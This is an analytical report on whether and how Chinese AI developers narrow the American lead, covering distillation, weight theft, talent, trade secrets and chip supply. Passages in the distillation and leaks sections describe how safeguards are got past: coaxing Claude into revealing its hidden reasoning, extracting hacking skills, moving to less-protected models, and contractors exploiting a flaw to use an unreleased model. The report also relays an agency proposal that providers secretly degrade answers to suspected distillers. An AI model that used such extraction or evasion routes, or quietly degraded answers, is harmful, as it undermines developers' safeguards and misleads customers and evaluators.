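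On this evidence, distillation is a real but secondary cause. It has probably sped up post-training, especially for agentic coding, and it lets a company copy a new capability from an American model within weeks. It doesn't explain how Chinese developers built large base models or ran reinforcement learning on them. Lambert doubts that anyone could easily convert its effect into months of lag. SCSP is far more alarmed by the practice, but agrees that no one can tell from benchmark scores which gains came from distillation and which from a developer's own work.

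### Defences

Developers first tried to make their models' outputs less useful for distillation by hiding the reasoning. Reasoning is more valuable than answers because it demonstrates methods that a student model can reuse, whereas an answer such as "the fault is in line 212" teaches it only one fact. OpenAI hid its models' reasoning from the start. Google showed Gemini's reasoning for a time and then hid it, which Lambert attributes to fear of distillation. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning. Several Chinese developers nevertheless found ways to get Claude to output its full reasoning. In August, Lambert wondered why American companies had been so slow to close known gaps while they asked the government for help.

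Anthropic announced stronger measures against distillation on 12 October. It made reasoning harder to move between accounts, added a two-stage filter that detects attempts to extract it, and began to ban, limit or charge persistent offenders, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic estimates that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, and that the filter wrongly flags fewer than one in every thousand innocent requests. The company says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

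Only Anthropic can check these figures, which cover only reasoning and only the extraction Anthropic knows about. A rival can still train on ordinary answers or use Claude as a grader. Martindale considers buying other people's conversations with American models a harder problem than direct attacks. SenseTime obtained Claude transcripts this way.

The three agencies recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts and quietly give suspected distillers worse answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists options such as limiting the depth of reasoning or switching the customer to a weaker model without notice. This would spoil a rival's training data without alerting the rival. Honest customers who are wrongly suspected would also get worse answers without knowing why, and safety researchers could misjudge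 the model. The agencies want companies to tell researchers and outside evaluators about such changes.

Lambert doubts that any of this can stop distillation entirely while companies sell access to their best models, and he expects limits on chip sales to do more. A company could keep its best model inside its own products, but he thinks no leading developer will risk giving up sales to programmers.

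Some evidence suggests that safeguards change what Chinese developers do. Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable 5, found that Anthropic's protections spoiled the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company because it judged them less well protected. The protections redirected Z.ai but did not stop it from releasing GLM-5.3 in August. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group. A single company's defences will therefore achieve little unless its competitors' are about as strong.

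No published evidence yet shows that the October measures have slowed Chinese progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell behind the new American models in November, but Moonshot had announced it in October, so most of its training must have happened before the measures could have had much effect. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, models whose post-training began after October should fall noticeably further behind during 2027, provided other American companies close the same gaps. Washington also announced tighter chip controls in November, which could produce the same result, so a longer lag would not prove that the October measures caused it.

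## Leaked, stolen and openly released weights

Distillation transfers only part of a model's ability, and the student model's developer must supply the rest. A copy of the weights would give a rival all of it at once. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's security disclosures, Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to use a model without its safeguards.

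### What a stolen copy is worth

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need the computing power to train it. xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. Nvidia's H200 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, training Grok 4 would take 40,000 H200s running for a year.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, or 1.4 terabytes at half a byte, a common form of compression that usually reduces quality only slightly. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten could just hold the compressed file, and two standard eight-chip servers would leave room for users' text. American companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, but Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte"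 in its February 2026 risk report, so a stolen Claude would probably need similar hardware.

Serving the public takes many more chips. DeepSeek disclosed in March 2025 that it was running V3 and R1 for all its users on an average of about 227 eight-chip servers, or roughly 1,800 chips. Those models have only a quarter as many weights as Kimi K3. A chip shortage would therefore limit commercial use of a stolen model much more than use by an intelligence agency, which could search for software flaws day and night with a few dozen servers.

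The thief would also avoid the safeguards that run outside the model, so the only one left would be the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Because Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, anyone who stole the public model's weights would have the restricted model too.

A copy of the weights would not include the training data, the training code or the developer's record of what had failed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that such know-how, unlike weights, is spread across source code, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. But a stolen model would be an ideal teacher for distillation, because the thief could see its full reasoning and its probability for every token, which American companies hide from customers. No one could cut off the thief's access, either.

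A rival that steals the leader's best model catches up immediately, but starts to fall behind again when the leader releases the next one, so it would have to keep stealing to stay level. Unless the stolen model speeds up the rival's own research, each theft saves it only the months it would have needed to reach that level unaided. For Mythos Preview, scaling01 forecast that this would take about 11 months from launch.

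An adversary could also steal a model that only its developer has tested, and comparisons of released models would not reveal the theft. Anthropic trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5, according to the commentator Zvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On Anthropic's general index, its lead was only about a month of progress, which Zvi suspects is an underestimate.

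### Known leaks and official allegations

The two best-known leaks came through people trusted with the files, and neither involved the best model of its day. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access.

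US officials have since accused China of stealing American AI, but their published accusations mostly describe distillation. TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'* reported that the White House had accused China of stealing AI models in a memo of April 2026, but in the memo itself the White House alleges campaigns "to distil" them. The NSA, CISA and the FBI make the same complaint in their September advisory, according to Townsend (2026) in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China claimed that DeepSeek staff had "infiltrated" American models and broken the companies' terms of service. China's embassy called the claims groundless, according to The Washington Times (2025). Breaking terms of service is also different from taking the weights. The prosecution of Linwei Ding,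 a former Google engineer, concerns files about chips and the software that runs them in large numbers, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*.

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that contractors at companies that label data for it had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, which was not public. Anthropic cut off this access within a day of learning about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights.

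No public evidence shows that a state has stolen the weights of an American frontier model. This is only weak evidence that none has, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the victim may not notice. Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. A company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government may classify what it knows. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied discussions about its technology, but not the models themselves. OpenAI had told its staff, but not the public or the FBI.

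The behaviour of Chinese companies offers some evidence against theft. A company that already had Claude's weights would have little reason to collect Claude's answers on the scale that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. The models Chinese companies have released have also stayed months behind American ones. But neither observation rules out theft by an intelligence service that kept the model to itself.

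### RAND's security levels

The usual standard for judging how well developers protect weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. It defines five security levels by the strongest attack that a developer's defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attack the defences should stop | Rough upper limit of the attacker's effort |
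|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state's hackers | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

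The step from level 4 to level 5 is the largest. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn level 5 into concrete requirements, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

Nevo and colleagues identified 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. An attacker can break into an employee's computer, tamper with a supplier's product, compromise the cloud company that hosts the model, get into the building or recruit someone who works there. A developer that blocks most of these routes may still lose its weights through one it has neglected.

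Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its most sensitive systems, which would slow a thief down. A 2.8-terabyte file would take 47 minutes to copy out at one gigabyte a second, but more than three days at ten megabytes a second, giving security staff a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and accepts sensitive commands only from approved network locations, which makes a stolen password less useful elsewhere.

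### Where the developers stand

Anthropic's own disclosures indicate that its security is below the level needed against China. When it introduced its current security standard in May 2025, Anthropic aimed it mainly at non-state attackers. Its February 2026 report again excluded skilled state hackers and insiders with lasting access to the systems that run the weights, because stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In August it added that no frontier developer had reached that level of security. The admission of weakness is credible because the company gains nothing by making it, but the claim that its competitors are no better serves its interests.

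On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at level 3, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights. The same week, the NSA warned that leading AI companies had made discoveries that threaten some forms of encryption, so the models may have become more valuable to steal.

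Even level 3 may be too high a rating. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are only as safe as the cloud providers that host them, and that Amazon or Google might be able to steal them without the rare techniques that Anthropic's standard excludes. Neither has an obvious motive to steal from a company it has invested in, but the argument matters more if a foreign intelligence service breaks into a cloud provider. Anthropic expects the risk to rise as it rents computing power from more suppliers with uneven security.

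Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a House hearing in April 2026 that "we are not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decides to steal them, according to a summary by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. He did not claim that a theft had taken place.

According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends security level 4 for the industry but has not reached it. One reason is that better security slows research. Rosen expects stronger protection to require cutting systems off from outside networks, vetting suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access. A company that did this alone would lose ground to its American competitors, which is an argument for a common rule. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should be required to do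 more. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments with them, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach the highest level. If a rival can steal each new model soon after it is finished, some loss of speed is worth accepting to keep the lead.

### American weights that need no stealing

Chinese military researchers have used Meta's openly released American weights. In November 2024 Reuters reported that six researchers from three Chinese institutions had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion weights for military use. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. The researchers trained the model, which they called ChatBIT, on about 100,000 military dialogue records to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta's licence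 forbade military use and Meta said the project was unauthorised, but the company had no practical way to stop it.

Llama was more useful to China as a starting point for other models than as a military tool. ChatBIT was a small model, already well behind the frontier, and Reuters found no sign that the army had put it into service. Chinese companies also learned from Llama. 01.AI, a Beijing start-up, used Llama's architecture for its Yi model of November 2023 and trained its own weights. This saved the company some design work but not the cost of training.

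American open-weight models offer Chinese developers less today. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 and Amazon later released Ergo, but by Raschka's count Ergo was almost three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026. By that measure, an American company could release a model almost three months ahead of Ergo without giving China anything stronger than it already has. This estimate is rough, because a model that is weaker overall may still be better at a dangerous skill such as hacking, which Moonshot deliberately limited in K3.1 Pro.

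Supporters of open release argue that if American weights are held back, people will use Chinese ones instead. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants stronger American open-weight models so that companies depend less on China, and it is investigating the delivery company DoorDash over its use of Chinese AI. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), when Hugging Face defended itself against OpenAI's agents in July 2026, it first tried American frontier models and then relied on a Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A ban on Chinese models would have removed that option, and no American company had published an equally good replacement.

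The case against releasing weights openly is that nobody can recall a published model. Anthropic, which sells closed models, tested open-weight models on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks and found them behind its best models but often still capable enough to cause concern. This matters less for China, which can build such models itself, than for states and groups that can't. An American release matters for China when the model is better than any its own companies have. If OpenAI or Anthropic published the weights of its strongest model, China would gain as much as it would by stealing them, and every other rival would get them too.

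## Talent, published research and trade secrets

A file of weights leaves out know-how that rivals can get from papers and published code, from people who change employers, and sometimes from stolen documents.

When a company launches a model, competitors immediately learn that its approach works. A paper can explain the approach in full, but the developer chooses when to publish and what to leave out. Employees who change jobs bring knowledge that papers omit, including detailed settings and failed experiments. Hiring them takes months, and their knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave. Stolen files can contain exact designs and code that nobody could reproduce from memory. A thief can copy the files in an afternoon, but engineers may need years to adapt them to different chips and software.

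### Who stays in the United States

Most of the Chinese AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 researchers with papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share of stayers could be between about 79 and 92 per cent. That is close to the historical rate of around 90 per cent for Chinese doctoral students, so years of political tension seem to have driven few established researchers away.

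The study can't show whether younger researchers still come. The best evidence on that is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, in which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang looked at where NeurIPS authors work in the year after the conference. The table takes their figures from Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* and InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). The last row is derived from the two above it.

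| | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 1,460 | 5,903 |
| Share of these working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Number of these working abroad | about 630 | about 1,830 |

In this sample, China had overtaken the United States as a workplace for top researchers, as newspapers reported. But the number of Chinese graduates working abroad almost tripled, and their share of the sample fell only slightly, from 20 to 18 per cent. China gained mainly because its universities supplied four times as many of the authors as before, and most of the additional graduates stayed. Some of that growth reflects a larger conference and better coverage of its authors.

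American institutions still depend heavily on these graduates. Qian puts them at 35.7 per cent of top US researchers in 2025, and Ma told an interviewer that their share had risen by four percentage points. But KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites an older Paulson Institute study that put the share at 38 per cent in 2022, so whether it has risen depends on which 2022 figure one uses.

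NeurIPS papers are also an imperfect guide to who can build a frontier model. Ma and Yang could include only authors who maintained a structured online profile, and a conference sample misses staff who don't publish. OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret, so the sample probably understates the American position at the frontier.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek is the best-documented example of a Chinese developer with mostly home-trained staff. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers and found reliable records for 201. Only 49 of those 201 had held a research position in the United States, most for a year or less.

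Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, covers 356 authors and seven papers, including the one on V4. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had some American affiliation. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* therefore exaggerates in claiming that a team "entirely educated in China" built DeepSeek's model. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers, so the core team may have more foreign experience than the rest, although some of the other 21 may have incomplete records.

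The update also reports that 70.3 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart treat this as a sign that the United States fails to keep the people it trains, but the sample can't show that because it includes only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. It would leave out a Chinese graduate who went to Stanford and then stayed at Google, whom Sheehan and Zhuang's sample would include.

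Qian concludes from the stay rates that talent flows only from China to the United States. Johnston and Zegart emphasise that China now trains frontier researchers who never study or work in America. The two claims are compatible, and the second matters more for the length of the lead. By Qian's count, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, so a few hundred good people can evidently keep a laboratory within months of the frontier. Ma and Yang's sample alone contains about 4,100 researchers working in China, 97 per cent of whom took their first degree there. A shortage of trained people is unlikely to explain why Chinese developers are behind, and preventing researchers from returning to China would not add much to the American lead.

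### What a returnee can bring

The ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who returned to China have had a disproportionate influence. Two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has since raised more than a billion dollars.

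Yang's career shows that one person can matter a great deal over several years. His company, Moonshot, took about three years to come within four or five months of the frontier with Kimi K3. But his best-known papers date from his doctorate, before ChatGPT existed, so he probably brought home skill, contacts and a reputation that attracted investors, rather than an American company's current secrets.

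Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent, where he is chief AI scientist, is a better test of whether a hire can transfer recent know-how. Suppose a laboratory has eight plausible ways to solve a training problem, only one of which works, and each takes two weeks to test. Testing them one at a time would take 4.5 trials on average, or nine weeks. An employee who already knows the answer would need only one trial, saving an average of seven weeks. Someone who knows the answers to several such problems could save months, until the laboratory reaches problems that the former employer had not yet solved.

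Tencent's results do not clearly show such a jump. Moonshot and Z.ai, not Tencent, made the Chinese models that came closest to the frontier in the summer of 2026. Tencent might have been further behind without Yao, but there is no way to check. A few people could plausibly shorten a laboratory's lag by months, but neither case demonstrates it.

### Pay, visas and limits on travel

Estimates of Chinese pay differ widely. InfoCom reports that Ma thinks it is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's. Qian puts it at about an eighth of what American laboratories pay. They may have different people in mind, since a company can match an American offer for a top researcher and still pay its ordinary engineers much less. Qian adds that the chip shortage makes Chinese laboratories less attractive because researchers can try out fewer ideas.

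Since 2018 Chinese students have faced long delays in renewing visas, and the United States restricts visas for some postgraduates with ties to institutions that serve China's military. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Ma and Yang think that more graduates probably stay in China because of both better opportunities at home and barriers to entering the United States. If so, the barriers weaken the American lead, because most of the researchers who get in stay.

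Beijing has also made it riskier for some people to leave. According to InfoCom, new rules let the authorities impose exit bans lasting months or years on Chinese citizens who break export controls in a way that threatens industrial or technological security. The rules could apply to an engineer who takes controlled technology to a foreign employer, but they are not a general ban on travel by AI staff.

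### How a published method spreads

Reasoning models show how quickly a method can spread from American to Chinese labs. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length, and published charts showing that results improved with more of this training, but it did not publish the training method. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online on 20 November, 69 days later. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's preview, with the weights and a paper describing how it had trained the model.

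The core of DeepSeek's method is simple. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward r, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one answer in four is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. In DeepSeek's paper, this kind of training raised an experimental model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

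DeepSeek had already published this scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1's preview, so it didn't need OpenAI to supply the algorithm. It could still learn from o1's launch that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth the computing power. The case is hard to classify as either imitation or independent work, because DeepSeek was already moving in this direction but OpenAI suspects it of also training on o1's outputs.

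DeepSeek's R1 paper made its training method available to everyone, including American companies. It also described two approaches that had failed, which competitors can normally find out only by hiring someone who knows or by repeating the experiments. DeepSeek withheld the training data and code, and within about a week Hugging Face started a public project to reconstruct them.

Keeping the method secret gave OpenAI a head start of two to four months here. Tighter rules on American publication would have changed little, because OpenAI had not published it. A method that needs far more computing power, or one that leaves no visible trace in the product, might take rivals longer to reproduce.

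### The case of Linwei Ding

The most prominent criminal case over stolen AI know-how concerns Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Zhisuan proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

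The files described the design of Google's Tensor Processing Units (its own AI chips), the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Google uses these to train and run large models, but the files would not have given Zhisuan a trained model. A Chinese company could have used the chip designs as a guide for its own, though it would still have needed a factory able to make them. The software was probably more useful in the short term, because large training runs lose time whenever a chip fails or waits for data, and a proven design for handling this could save engineers a lot of trial and error.

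In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intend the theft to benefit a foreign government or know that it will. In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of espionage. Chhabria found no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, only that Ding had later "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal and Ding against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

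In October the State Department sanctioned the start-up programme MiraclePlus, three firms linked to it, and Zhisuan. It accused MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

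Ding's theft probably did not shorten China's lag. Zhisuan has produced no leading model, and Ding's lawyers argued at trial that prosecutors had no evidence of commercial use, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Still, the theft shows that an engineer with ordinary access could take valuable designs out of Google over the course of a year.

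Prosecutors have also struggled to prove espionage in the chip industry. A San Francisco judge cleared the Chinese manufacturer Fujian Jinhua of stealing designs from the American memory maker Micron, as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reported. Several earlier cases against Chinese researchers at American institutions also collapsed. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so an acquittal doesn't establish that no state was involved, and a competent intelligence service would try to leave less evidence than Ding did. But no trade-secret case in an American court has yet tied stolen material to a leading Chinese model.

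## Chips and computing power

Chinese developers still need chips to build and run their own models, however much they learn from American developers. The US government has aimed its main export controls at those chips and the machines that make them.

### How a country with fewer chips can follow

Computing power limits how large a model a developer can train, how many ideas it can test beforehand, and how many users or AI agents it can serve afterwards. If testing an idea takes 1,000 chips for a week, a laboratory with 5,000 research chips can test five ideas a week, while one with 50,000 can test fifty and will usually find the good ones sooner.

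A follower can match a leader's earlier results with less computing power because methods improve. Research by Epoch AI, cited in EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, found that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Epoch AI also estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

Suppose country A trains its best model on 100,000 chips and country B has 25,000 chips for the same purpose. If B never gets another chip, it has to wait for the number of chips needed to match A's model to halve twice, which takes 16 months at one halving every eight months. If B's stock instead doubles every nine months, the two trends together halve its disadvantage every 4.2 months (1 ÷ (1/8 + 1/9)), and it catches up with A's old model after about eight and a half months. By then B has the roughly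 48,000 chips needed to match that model.

But A's stock has grown to over 190,000 chips in the meantime, and A has the same improved methods, so B again cannot match A's newest model. To take the lead, B would have to devote four times as large a share of its chips to one training run as A does, or find a method that A lacks. If B's stock stops growing, B improves at about half A's pace, and its lag grows by almost half a month every month.

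The eight-month figure is uncertain, with a range of five to 14 months. Across that range, B's lag with a growing stock would be six to 11 months.

### How much compute each country has

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure includes chips China makes itself. An earlier count by Epoch AI put China's share at 15 per cent in May 2025, but it covered only large clusters, so the two figures don't show that China's share has fallen.

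The simple model above predicts that a sevenfold disadvantage would produce a lag of about a year, but the measured lag is about six months. Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, which national totals don't include. They also save computing power by using distillation and proven American methods. National totals are a poor guide to individual laboratories because, according to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers.

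The largest Chinese and American sites differ in computing power even more than the national totals do. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a common unit. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both sites ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about six months at Horinger and less than two weeks at Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

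### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. The table compares the newest Ascend chip with Nvidia's B300 and the generation after it, Rubin. The Rubin figures come from Tom's Hardware and the rest from Epoch AI.

| | Ascend 950DT | B300 | Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 4-bit numbers (10¹⁵ operations a second) | 2 | 13.5 | 35 to 50 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 | 19 to 22 |
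| Estimated price | $20,000 | $40,000 | – |

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its memory. It often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model writes an answer, because the chip must reread the model's weights for every token. Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as many operations per dollar as Huawei's Ascend, but the two have the same bandwidth per dollar. On paper, Huawei is therefore closer to Nvidia in running models than in training them. Nvidia's better software probably widens both gaps in practice.

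Huawei also makes fewer chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's output would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power, at 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million. Even at the end of Epoch's range of estimates most favourable to Huawei, the figure is only 6 per cent.

The main bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips this year use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower ordinary memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled parts. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's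 output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

SemiAnalysis forecasts higher output of the processors themselves. It calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions a year if it gave Huawei all its advanced capacity. This is compatible with Epoch's estimate, because those processors would still need fast memory.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its new SuperPoD links 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can reach every other at full speed, but distant chips in a SuperPoD share connections that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this congestion slows the system.

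### Lawful purchases and smuggling

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, opened a legal route for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. Among other conditions, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. It also requires buyers to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

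The decision could have mattered a great deal, because an H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, and a million of them would add more computing power than Huawei's entire output for 2026. But by the spring, customs disputes and Washington's conditions on use were blocking deliveries, according to Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году*. Chinese authorities were also advising companies to buy domestic chips. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that Beijing had already warned companies off a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in August 2025.

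Smuggling has probably supplied much more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the computing power in the country. Epoch AI bases this estimate largely on indictments and press reports, and it is somewhat higher than other researchers' estimates.

Trade records offer some support for the large estimates of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth only $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS is surely right that it missed most of the trade, since it had only six months of government records.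 But this means the large estimates depend on inference.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also often rent chips abroad that they were forbidden to buy. A developer in Beijing can rent a data centre in Malaysia, send its training program over the internet and download the finished weights. BIS acknowledged this gap in October 2023, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have partly closed it, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

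The gap became a political problem in November 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese and other customers. According to C4ADS, Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and its opaque ownership may have links to China. US officials suspect the company of diverting chips to China, which would be illegal, although renting them out abroad was generally legal. Neither the diversion nor the ownership links have been proven.

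Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had once led Megaspeed, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. His resignation was short-lived. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* cites a New York Times report that US authorities believe Chinese intelligence had recruited the former Megaspeed executive, a claim China rejects.

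The affair also exposed a dispute inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*, which cited the South China Morning Post. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a clash with Beijing.

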